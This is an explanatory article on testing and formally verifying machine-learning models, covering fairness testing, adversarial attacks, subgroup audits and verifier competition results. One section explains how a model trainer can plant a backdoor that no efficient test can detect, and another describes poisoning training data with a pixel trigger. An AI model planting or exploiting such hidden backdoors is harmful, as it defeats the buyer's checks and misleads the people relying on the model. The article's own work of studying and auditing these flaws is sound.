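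Open-source developers seldom run such searches for fairness. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) read the test code of 11 projects for *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* and reported that bias and fairness accounted for 6% of the testing in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision.

### Random trials

Suppose the lender draws 1,000 applications at random, changes the group in each, and finds that the decision never changes. If a share p of all applications violates the property, the chance of finding no violations in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.003, so the lender can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.3%. In general, n trials without a violation give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

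That limit still allows 3,000 violations in a million applications, and it applies only to the distribution the lender sampled from. If one application in a million violates the property, 1,000 random trials have a 0.1% chance of including one, but an applicant who knows how to trigger the violation can do so every time.

When a model has many inputs, deliberately chosen changes can move its score far more than random ones. Take a score that adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and let every pixel change by at most ε. Someone who knows the weights can raise the score by 10,000ε by changing every pixel in the direction that increases it. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about √10,000 × ε = 100ε. Suppose the label flips once the score has risen by 5,000ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that random changes flip it is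 below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. No feasible number of random trials would find a counterexample, although anyone who knows the weights could construct one directly.

### Generating cases from a specification

Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, use the specification itself to choose the tests. The user writes an assumption about the inputs (two applications agree on everything except gender) and an assertion about the outputs (the decisions are equal). Their tool then works in a loop:

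1. Query the model on random inputs, and train a simpler model, either a decision tree or a small neural network, to imitate its answers.
2. Translate the imitation and the negation of the property into a logical formula, and pass it to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample for the imitation.
3. Run each solution on the real model, and keep it if it violates the property there too.
4. Otherwise, add it to the training data with the real model's answer. After several such misses, retrain the imitation and return to step 2.

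Every violation the tool reports is therefore genuine. But if the solver finds no counterexample, this proves only that the imitation satisfies the property.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether changing gender alone ever changed the predictions of six classifiers, using the Adult census data and a German credit dataset. Two of the classifiers were trained with methods designed for fairness. For one of these, on Adult, their new tool found an average of 81 violating pairs per run when used with a decision tree, while two specialised fairness testers found about four and about one. For an ordinary classifier on the same data, one of the specialised testers found no violating pairs in 20 runs, but the new tool averaged 70 when used with a neural network.

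The choice of imitation could matter just as much. On the credit data, the tree version found 121 pairs for one of the fairness-trained classifiers, while the network version found none. For the other fairness-trained classifier, the tree version found none and the network version found 20. For either classifier, a tester who ran only the wrong version would have reported no counterexamples.

Sharma and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in an experiment with handwritten digits. They added 10,000 images containing a planted pixel pattern to the training data, all labelled as the same digit, and then tested whether the trained network assigned that digit to every image with the pattern. An adaptive random tester, which is designed to spread its inputs widely, found no exception in any of the 16 combinations of pattern, digit and network they tested, while the tool with a neural network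 found one in every run.

These images had only 100 pixels, and Sharma and colleagues expect the solver to work poorly with thousands. Their method also cannot test statistical properties such as the parity gap.

### Relations between runs

A tester who doesn't know the right decision on a loan application may still know how two decisions should be related. For example, if a lender refuses an applicant, it should still refuse if that applicant's income falls. Metamorphic testing transforms an input and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) provides a language for writing such relations. A violation of a k-safety property can be shown with k runs of the model. The income rule, causal fairness and local robustness each need two runs. One of the paper's properties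 needs 20. A program that lands a simulated spacecraft attempts ten landings on the original ground and ten on lower ground, using the same random seeds, and should have at least as many successes on the lower ground because landing there is easier.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for several kinds of models, and ran 5,000 tests of each property with ten different random seeds. They found violations of 24. Four of the other six concerned features that almost never affected the models' output, so the models satisfied those properties trivially.

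For most models, this search is only partly directed. The specification determines how to transform an input, but the tool picks the original at random from the test set, so it can easily miss rare violations. For one property of a network that predicts reoffending, ten runs found five violations in total, so at least five of the runs found none. Each of those clean runs would have justified the claim that the violation rate was below 0.06%, which was probably true, but not the false claim that the property held.

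Developers can also train on the violations they find. When Christakis and colleagues did this for the landing program, the best version had fewer violations in eight of ten training runs. After such training, finding no violations with the same search is weaker evidence than it would have been before, because training may have removed only the kinds of violation that this search finds.

### Attacks on image classifiers

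A tester with access to an image classifier's network can compute how changing each pixel affects the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. Projected gradient descent uses this information to search for a counterexample to local robustness. It starts near the original image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε, and repeats. Testers usually try several starting points, and the search succeeds if the label changes.

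The usual summary is accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 300 of those. Its accuracy under attack is 60%, but this is only an upper bound on the share of images it classifies correctly and robustly, because a better attack might break another 500. A lower bound requires a proof that no counterexample exists.

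For years, researchers proposed defences that stopped existing attacks but failed against later ones. In 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another, cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network. A year later, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with a 100% success rate. The distilled networks still had counterexamples, but the earlier attack missed them because distillation had made the gradients it relied on vanishingly small.

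Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. When a defence rounded the pixel values, for example, the gradient was zero almost everywhere, so they computed it using a smooth approximation of the rounding. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented 13 more defences whose inventors had tried to attack them.

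Part of the problem was that researchers tuned the attacks used to test their own defences and had little reason to tune them well. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. They tested more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

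Developers now usually run AutoAttack at a standard radius, so that they can compare the model with others on the public leaderboard RobustBench. Somebody, preferably an outsider, then designs an attack for the particular defence, because a fixed set of attacks cannot cover every way of hiding a gradient. An attack is probably faulty if accuracy does not fall to zero as the radius grows, or if following the gradient works no better than adding random noise.

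Language-model agents can do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built an agent that broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those taken from research code. These results are from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### A confidence interval for individual fairness

Gradient attacks also work for individual fairness, given a measure of how different two people are for the task. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* turns such an attack into an estimate with a confidence interval. The auditor samples people independently of the model's training. Starting from each person, the attack takes a fixed number of steps towards a higher loss, with a penalty for moving to someone who differs in ways relevant to the task, but none for moving in directions associated with race or gender.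 The auditor then divides the loss at the end by the loss at the start. A ratio near 1 means that the attack found no similar person for whom the model's loss is much higher.

The audit value is the mean of this ratio over the population. If n people have a mean ratio S and a standard deviation V, the 95% interval for the audit value is

S ± 1.96 V/√n

With 400 people, a mean of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the interval runs from 1.28 to 1.52. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the lower bound is 1.40 − 1.645 × 0.06 = 1.30. This exceeds a tolerance of 1.25, so the auditor rejects the claim that the model is fair.

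Nobody can be sure of finding the similar person whom the model treats worst, so the audit value is defined using the point the attack reaches after a fixed number of steps. This definition allows ordinary sampling theory to apply. In large samples, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however short the attack. But a short attack can miss a serious violation, and the interval does not account for this. On the Adult dataset, the test rejected unfair classifiers only when the attack ran for long enough.

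With 500 steps and ten repetitions, the lower bound for an ordinary neural network averaged 3.68, and the test rejected it every time. A classifier trained for group fairness had a gap of only 0.001 between men's and women's error rates, compared with 0.151 for the ordinary network, but its lower bound was even higher, at 5.71. A third classifier, trained for individual fairness, had a lower bound of 1.02 and always passed. Its training method, like the audit, searches for similar people with a higher loss and uses a measure of similarity built in the same way, so a different search might have produced a higher bound.

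### The worst-treated subgroup

An auditor looking for the worst-treated group has a very large number of candidates to consider. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, and a model that approves only Black men and white women. The model approves half of each race and half of each gender, so an audit of either attribute alone finds nothing wrong. Yet it refuses every Black woman and every white man. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects this pattern with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically as Black women, partly because it worried that the number of protected classes would multiply.

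With d yes-or-no attributes, the definition of a group can require "yes", require "no" or ignore the attribute, which gives 3ᵈ groups, or about 3.5 billion for 20 attributes. The amount of data needed grows far more slowly. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare each group's share of the approved applicants with its share of the refused ones, and take the largest difference over all groups. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true maximum exceeds the measured one by at most

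4 √[ (2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N ]

where N is the size of the smaller sample. For 20 attributes and δ = 0.025, this margin is 0.19 with 10,000 people in each sample and 0.06 with 100,000. An auditor with twice as many attributes needs roughly twice as many people for the same margin.

Computation is the harder problem. Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness as a group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. (A small group can therefore fare very badly and still have a low score. If the lender approves three of ten applicants over 75, and 584 of all 1,000, the score is only 0.003.) Suppose a model approves half the population, and a group with share α has an approval rate of 0.5 + β. If we predict that the model approved everyone in the group and refused everyone else, we will be right about a randomly chosen applicant with probability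 0.5 + 2αβ. Group membership therefore predicts the decision better as the unfairness, αβ, increases.

Finding the worst-treated group therefore amounts to finding the rule about protected attributes that best predicts the model's decisions. Theorists call this problem agnostic learning and believe that no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem) can always solve it, even for rules as simple as "female and over 60". Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is also hard in this sense. Under standard assumptions, there are populations in which no efficient algorithm can reliably find an unfair group when one exists.

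Real populations may be easier to audit than the worst case, but Hsu and colleagues show that auditing can still be computationally hard when the features are normally distributed. They define a group by whether a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a meaningful audit of these groups, even if it only has to report whether an unfair group exists. They give an efficient approximate method for groups whose boundary passes through the centre of the population, so that each group contains exactly half of it.

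Auditors can use a fast heuristic, as Kearns and colleagues do with linear regression, and accept that it may miss a group. Or they can use mixed-integer optimisation, an exact search that may take exponential time. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, use the exact search and prove that their earlier measure and that of Kearns and colleagues identify the same worst-treated group. The public toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes this kind of search. If the solver runs to completion, its result amounts to a proof that no group in the sample scores worse, which is more than a failed search shows. Hsu and colleagues object that such solvers owe some of their speed to numerical shortcuts, which make a report that no unfair group exists unreliable. The objection affects only those reports, because an auditor can check any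 group the solver does find by counting.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Whoever trains a model can deliberately plant a flaw in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can hide the backdoor from every efficient test.

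The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" can alter any model, using digital signatures. Only the holder of a key can produce a valid signature for a piece of data, but anyone can check one. The altered model checks whether certain details of an application form a valid signature for the rest, and if they do, it changes its decision. A tester who can only run the model and doesn't have the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the change, so it is infeasible for them to find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

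This protects the backdoor only from testers who cannot look inside the model. A second construction hides it even from someone who has the complete model and its training data, but it works only for certain training methods that use random features. The company follows the prescribed method exactly, except that it chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. A tester would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable to tell these numbers from random ones. A similar construction for simple networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to one another.

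The bank's random tests remain valid, because ordinary applications almost never trigger the backdoor. Claims about robustness are much harder to support. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. The backdoored method can then produce a classifier that has a counterexample close to every input, but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a robust one. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored classifier, so an efficient one cannot certify the robust classifier either, because doing so would distinguish the two.

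Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that ordinary models contain such flaws, and they leave open which other popular training methods allow them. Their result applies to a buyer who has reason to distrust the maker. The buyer could train the model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this. Adding random noise to every input can neutralise a backdoor if the buyer knows how large the malicious changes are, though a maker who knows about the noise can plan for it. The buyer could also demand a cryptographic proof that the maker trained the model as agreed, using random numbers that the buyer supplied. This works if the maker provides only computing power, but it is much harder to arrange if the buyer also relies on the maker to decide how to train the model.

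## Proving a property for every input in a region

An attack tests inputs one at a time, so it can never check every input in a continuous region. A verifier instead computes bounds on the model's outputs over the whole region at once. If those bounds rule out a violation, the region contains no counterexample.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verifiers are designed for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Take a network with two inputs and two of these units:

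f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

A positive output means "stop sign", and any other output means "no stop sign". At the input (1, 0), f = 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Local robustness at this input means f stays positive whenever each coordinate moves by at most ε.

With ε = 0.5, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic carries these ranges through the network one operation at a time:

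1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0 and 2.
2. ReLU leaves both ranges as they are.
3. The two outputs add up to something between 0 and 4, so f lies between −0.5 and 3.5.

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation does not show whether f stays positive. The true value of f never gets close to −0.5, because x₁ + x₂ reaches 0 only if x₂ = −0.5 and x₁ − x₂ only if x₂ = 0.5, so they can't both be 0 at the same input. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as unrelated.

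Symbolic bounds keep the formulas as well as the ranges. Neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can be negative here, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and f = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving f = 2x₁ − 0.5. Since x₁ is at least 0.5, f is at least 0.5, which proves robustness at ε = 0.5.

At ε = 0.8 the region includes the input (0.2, 0), where f = 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so this input is a counterexample and robustness fails. The true limit is ε = 0.75, because the lowest value of f in the region is 1.5 − 2ε for any ε up to 1. Interval arithmetic proves robustness only for ε below 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.75 the property holds, but interval arithmetic can't prove it.

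### Linear bounds

At ε = 0.6 both sums range from −0.2 to 2.2, so either could be negative, and we can no longer replace ReLU with a single linear formula. Linear bound propagation encloses the ReLU between straight lines. If a unit's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, Gokavarapu (2025) calls such a unit unstable and builds a verifier around these inequalities. The inequalities hold for every s in the range, so any bound that follows from them is valid.

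The tightness of the bound depends on which lines the verifier uses. With z ≥ s for both units, f ≥ 2x₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0.3, which proves robustness at ε = 0.6. With z ≥ 0 for both, we only get f ≥ −0.5. Any line z ≥ αs with α from 0 to 1 is also valid. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses gradient ascent to find slopes that give tight bounds.

Even the best lines can be too loose to prove a true property. At ε = 0.6, for example, f stays below 2.75, since its maximum is 2 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 2.7. But the upper line for each unit is z ≤ (11/12)(s + 0.2), and adding the two gives f ≤ (11/12)(2x₁ + 0.4) − 0.5. This bound can be as high as 2.8, so it can't prove that f stays below 2.75.

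### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into parts and computes new bounds for each. One way is to split on the sign of an unstable unit's input. For the claim that f stays below 2.75, three parts are enough:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and f = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is at least −0.6, x₁ is at most 0.6, so f is at most 0.7.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then f = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Neither coordinate can exceed 0.6, so f is again at most 0.7.
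- If both sums are at least zero, f = 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at most 2.7.

These parts cover the whole region and f is below 2.75 in each, so the claim holds.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. At ε = 0.5, cutting the range of x₂ into four equal pieces raises the interval-arithmetic lower bound from −0.5 to 0.25, which is enough for a proof. This works well with two inputs, but a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. The verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

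### Exact solvers and the worst case

Exact solvers determine whether a counterexample exists. The solver takes the limits on the input, the network's equations and the negation of the property, and searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. Some of these solvers combine logic with arithmetic (satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT), while others use mixed-integer programming, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that records whether it is on.

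Once the solver has fixed the sign of every unit's input, only linear inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. The two-unit network has four cases. At ε = 0.6, f is at least 0.3 in three of them. In the fourth, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at most zero, which is impossible because x₁ is at least 0.4. The solver can record a short proof of this: adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and twice −x₁ ≤ −0.4 gives 0 ≤ −0.8, which is false. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 form a Farkas certificate, which anyone can check by exact arithmetic without trusting the solver. Gokavarapu proposes keeping a certificate for each part that the verifier rules out and combining them into a proof for the whole region. The organisers of the verification competition hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports "holds".

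With n unstable units there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. Solvers usually avoid most of them, but probably no solver can do so on every network. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why by turning 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into questions about networks. The task in 3-SAT is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds, so one unit can check one clause. Further units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A formula with k variables and m clauses becomes a network with a single hidden layer of m + 2k units, and the network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do that.

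The worst case is a poor guide to typical problems, though. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 random formulas in the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables.

### The Lipschitz check

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. If the output starts at a margin m above the threshold, no input within ε can bring it down to the threshold as long as

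m > K × ε

In the two-unit network, the margin at (1, 0) is 1.5. When each coordinate moves by at most ε, f changes by at most 2ε, so K = 2 and the check proves robustness for every ε below 0.75, which is the true limit.

However, the smallest valid K is hard to compute for a large network, so developers usually compute a constant for each layer and multiply them. Here, moving each coordinate by ε can change each sum by 2ε, and adding the two units' outputs can double that again, which gives K = 4. The provable radius drops to 0.375, the same as for interval arithmetic. The overestimate can grow with every layer. If each of ten layers doubled it, the provable radius would be about a thousand times too small. The check is therefore most useful for networks trained to have a small constant.

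For a classifier with several labels, the margin is the top score's lead over each of the other scores, and K limits how fast that lead can shrink as the input changes. Once K is known, checking an input takes one run of the network and a comparison. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* builds this check into the model, which returns an extra label, "cannot certify this point", whenever the margin is too small.

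### When a verifier cannot decide

| Method | What it can establish | What it returns when it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | The property holds | "Unknown" |
| Linear bound propagation | The property holds | "Unknown" |
| Branch and bound | The property holds, or a counterexample | A timeout, with some parts still open |
| Exact solver | The property holds, or a counterexample | A timeout, or it runs out of memory |
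| Lipschitz check | The property holds | "Not certified" |

Most tools combine several methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, first runs a gradient attack, then tries linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither is conclusive.

A verifier can leave some inputs undecided, so its results give a range for the share of images that a model classifies both correctly and robustly. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. All six came from certified training, which includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective to make the finished network easier to verify. Even so, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out.

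Two of the classifiers were trained for the same radius, 2/255 of the pixel range, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour photographs. One was a wider version of the other. The figures come from Ladner and colleagues, and the last column adds the timeouts to the proven share:

| Network | Correct | Correct and proven robust | Timed out | Highest possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
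| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network has the higher proven share, but the wide one could still be more robust. Some of its checks timed out, so its true share could be as high as 74.61%. Ranking the two by proven accuracy alone would confuse how robust a network is with how easy it is to verify.

### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits add up to at most six hours. The organisers run all the verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost, and teams choose their verifiers' settings before the final instances are public.

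The 2025 edition had the same 10-point reward and 150-point penalty as the 2026 one. An answer of "unknown", a timeout or a crash scored zero, and tools got no extra points for speed. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, and added up the results, so a benchmark of 12 instances counted as much as one of 1,080. Participants voted on the benchmarks, and the regular track consisted of those that at least half of the participants supported.

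Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in an extended track. The networks included image classifiers, aircraft controllers, malware detectors and classifiers for sentences. The smallest had about 100 parameters and the largest, the image classifier VGG16, had 138 million. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The leading tools solved this many instances in the regular track:

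| Tool | 2025, of 2,699 | 2026, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 2,092 (78%) | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 (90%) | 2,637 (78%) |

The two years are not directly comparable, because seven of the 2025 extended benchmarks moved into the regular track in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it came within 56 instances of a tool that has been in development for years.

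These percentages make verification look easier than it is for most practical networks. In 2025, 1,080 of the 2,699 instances came from one benchmark about sentences, whose networks have 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 95% to 92% and PyRAT's from 78% to 69%. Other benchmarks make verification look harder, because their designers removed the instances that simple linear bounds could already prove.

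The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGG16, although some of those allowed changes to only one pixel. It solved 125 of 200 instances for two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed both the easy proofs and the instances where an attack succeeded. In 2026, ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 instances. It received full marks under the scoring rules because no tool found a counterexample to any of those instances.

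The competition also has a benchmark for recognising road signs. Most layers in its networks use only +1 and −1 as weights, and the best network classifies 96% of German signs correctly. In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 instances and couldn't decide the other two. The verifier worked well here, because its counterexamples showed that the networks were not robust.

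Some of the "holds" answers in the competition are not proofs. The tool NNV sometimes uses a statistical method with only a probabilistic guarantee, and SobolBox can answer "holds" after only sampling and optimisation, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. Rounding and programming errors can also make answers unreliable, even from tools that are sound in theory.

### Fairness for every possible applicant

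Causal fairness is easy to check for one applicant, by running the model once for each group. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, call this local individual fairness. Global individual fairness requires the same for every possible applicant:

for all x and all groups s₁ and s₂: M(x, s₁) = M(x, s₂)

Here x stands for everything in the application except the group. With ten features of 20 values each, there are about ten trillion possible applications, so running the model on all of them is impractical. The verifier can instead join two copies of the network, give them the same x but different groups, and look for an x that leads to different decisions.

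In the two-unit network, let x₂ be the applicant's group, coded as +1 or −1, and let a positive output mean approval. Changing x₂ from +1 to −1 only swaps the two ReLU terms, so f stays the same and the network is fair to every possible applicant. But a verifier that uses one copy of the network for each group and bounds their outputs separately can't prove this. Both outputs are exactly zero at x₁ = −0.5, so any range of x₁ around that point, however small, includes both approvals and refusals for each copy. The verifier has to bound the difference between the two outputs. Near x₁ = −0.5 both copies reduce to x₁ + 0.5, so the difference is zero and the decisions agree.

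The competition's 2026 edition introduced a new version of its standard format that, unlike earlier versions, can describe a property involving several runs of a network.

Zhang and Sun report that Biswas and Rajan applied Fairify, a verifier for global individual fairness, to 25 classifiers that researchers often use in fairness testing. Fairify found violations in 19 and could not decide the other six, so it proved none of them fair. For one classifier trained on the Adult census data, Fairify divided the input space into 16,000 parts but got through only 21 in about three hours, finding violations in 15 and leaving six undecided.

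A simple score shows why the violations are not surprising. A lender approves applicants whose score w·x + a·s is positive, where s is +1 or −1 depending on the group. If a is nonzero, changing an applicant's group changes the score by 2|a|, which reverses the decision for any applicant whose w·x is closer to zero than |a|. When the features can vary continuously across the threshold, such an applicant always exists, even if a is tiny. Global fairness therefore rules out even a small influence of the group near the boundary between approval and refusal.

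A lender can trivially prove global causal fairness by leaving the group out of the model's inputs. M(x, s) then reduces to M(x), so the property holds for everyone, even if the model relies on proxies for the group. A proof of this property is therefore limited evidence that a model is fair, however difficult the proof was to obtain.

### Training that is meant to keep a model fair

Zhang and Sun try to avoid verifying the finished model by starting with a fair network and keeping it fair throughout training. Their method has two steps:

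1. Give all weights random values close to zero and use Fairify to prove that the resulting network is fair.
2. Train it on data in which the group is partly random. For two groups, each person keeps the recorded group with probability e^γ/(e^γ + 1) and otherwise gets the other one. Choose γ so that the average update to the weights that carry information about the group is zero.

Fairify proved all six initial networks fair, in between 2 and 38 minutes. The initial network for Adult had an accuracy of about 75%, close to what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Such a network is easy to verify because its output hardly changes with its input.

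After training, Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of everyone in the test data and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. With their method, it stayed the same for everyone in all six datasets. On data about law students, an ordinary network gave the same prediction for only 25.6% of people when their gender changed, and the best of three earlier methods with some kind of fairness guarantee did so for 98.62%. Accuracy was almost identical to that of ordinary training (84.40% against 84.41%), and on Adult the new method took 2% longer. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%.

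The paper's argument doesn't establish the guarantee for all inputs that it claims. Its main theorem is only that the network after an update "is expected to be individually fair". If the score w·x + a·s from earlier starts with a = 0, and a coin toss decides each person's group during training, the updates to a are zero on average, but the update from a particular batch of 64 people will rarely be exactly zero. Once a differs from zero, some applicants near the threshold get a different decision when their group changes. Zhang and Sun bound the probability that one update strays by more than a chosen amount, and a larger sample makes this less likely. But training involves tens of thousands of updates, and the property has to hold for every input, so even a tiny deviation breaks it.

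Fairify was run on the initial networks, while the trained networks were checked only on the test data. Treated as a random sample, the test results still limit how common violations can be. With no violations among about 4,500 law students, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate in the same population is below about 0.07%. The German credit test set has only 200 people, so the corresponding limit is 1.5%. Proving the property for every input would require running a sound verifier on the trained network.

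### Decision trees

Global fairness is much easier to check for a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about an applicant and ends at a leaf with a decision. Suppose the lender's tree has these leaves, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

| Leaf | Income | Savings | Group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 or more | any | any | approve |
| 2 | under 30 | under 10 | any | refuse |
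| 3 | under 30 | 10 or more | A | approve |
| 4 | under 30 | 10 or more | B | refuse |

The check for causal fairness takes each pair of leaves with different decisions, ignores the conditions on group, and tests whether one applicant could satisfy the remaining conditions of both. Only leaves 3 and 4 overlap. An applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 15 gets the loan in group A but not in group B. The check also proves that the tree is fair to everyone outside this overlap, i.e. anyone with an income of at least 30 or savings under 10.

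This result follows from the tree alone, so it stays the same whoever applies. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 4,950 pairs to compare. The lender also learns which applicants the violation affects, in terms a loan officer could understand.

Most tree models used in practice add up the scores of many trees. A verifier has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and 100 trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations. Most are impossible, but the worst case is again exponential. A quick check, similar to the Lipschitz check, calculates the most that a change of group could alter each tree's score, which is zero if the tree does not use group, and adds these amounts up. Any applicant whose total score is further than this sum from the threshold gets the same decision in either group. Applicants closer to the threshold have to be checked with an exact solver.

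### From test images to new images

Most robustness proofs for image classifiers cover only small regions around test images and guarantee nothing about images outside them. The 10,000 regions of radius 2/255 around CIFAR-10 test images together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁵⁰⁰ of the space of possible images. A new photograph given to the model in use will almost certainly differ from every test image by more than 2/255 in at least one pixel, so none of the proofs will apply to it.

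The results still support a statistical conclusion. Each image has a yes-or-no outcome, like a loan approval, depending on whether the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves it robust. For the standard CIFAR-10 network in the table above, 66.04% of 10,000 images met both conditions, with a 95% interval of 65.1% to 67.0%. About two-thirds of new images will also meet both conditions if they come from the same population and nobody used the test images to choose the network. This is a weaker claim than a proof because it describes an average over the population and doesn't identify which new images will meet the conditions.

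To check a new image, the user can run the verifier on it when it arrives. This helps even if an attacker has already changed the image by at most ε, because the original is then within ε of the received image. If every image within that distance gets the same label, the original would have got that label too. The Lipschitz check is fast enough for this, but a complete verifier that needs minutes per image is too slow for a moving car. The proof also shows only that the label is stable. The standard network misclassifies about 16% of test images, and some of those wrong labels could be stable.

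For some models, a verifier can cover a region that doesn't depend on test data. ACAS Xu, a long-running benchmark in the competition, has 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden units and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can specify whole ranges of situations directly. Some of the 186 instances originally took days or never finished, but in 2025 three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per instance. Another benchmark covers the entire bounded state space of control systems with two to six state variables. Its networks mark some states as safe, and the verifier must prove that these states meet the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the safe set. In both years, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other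 six.

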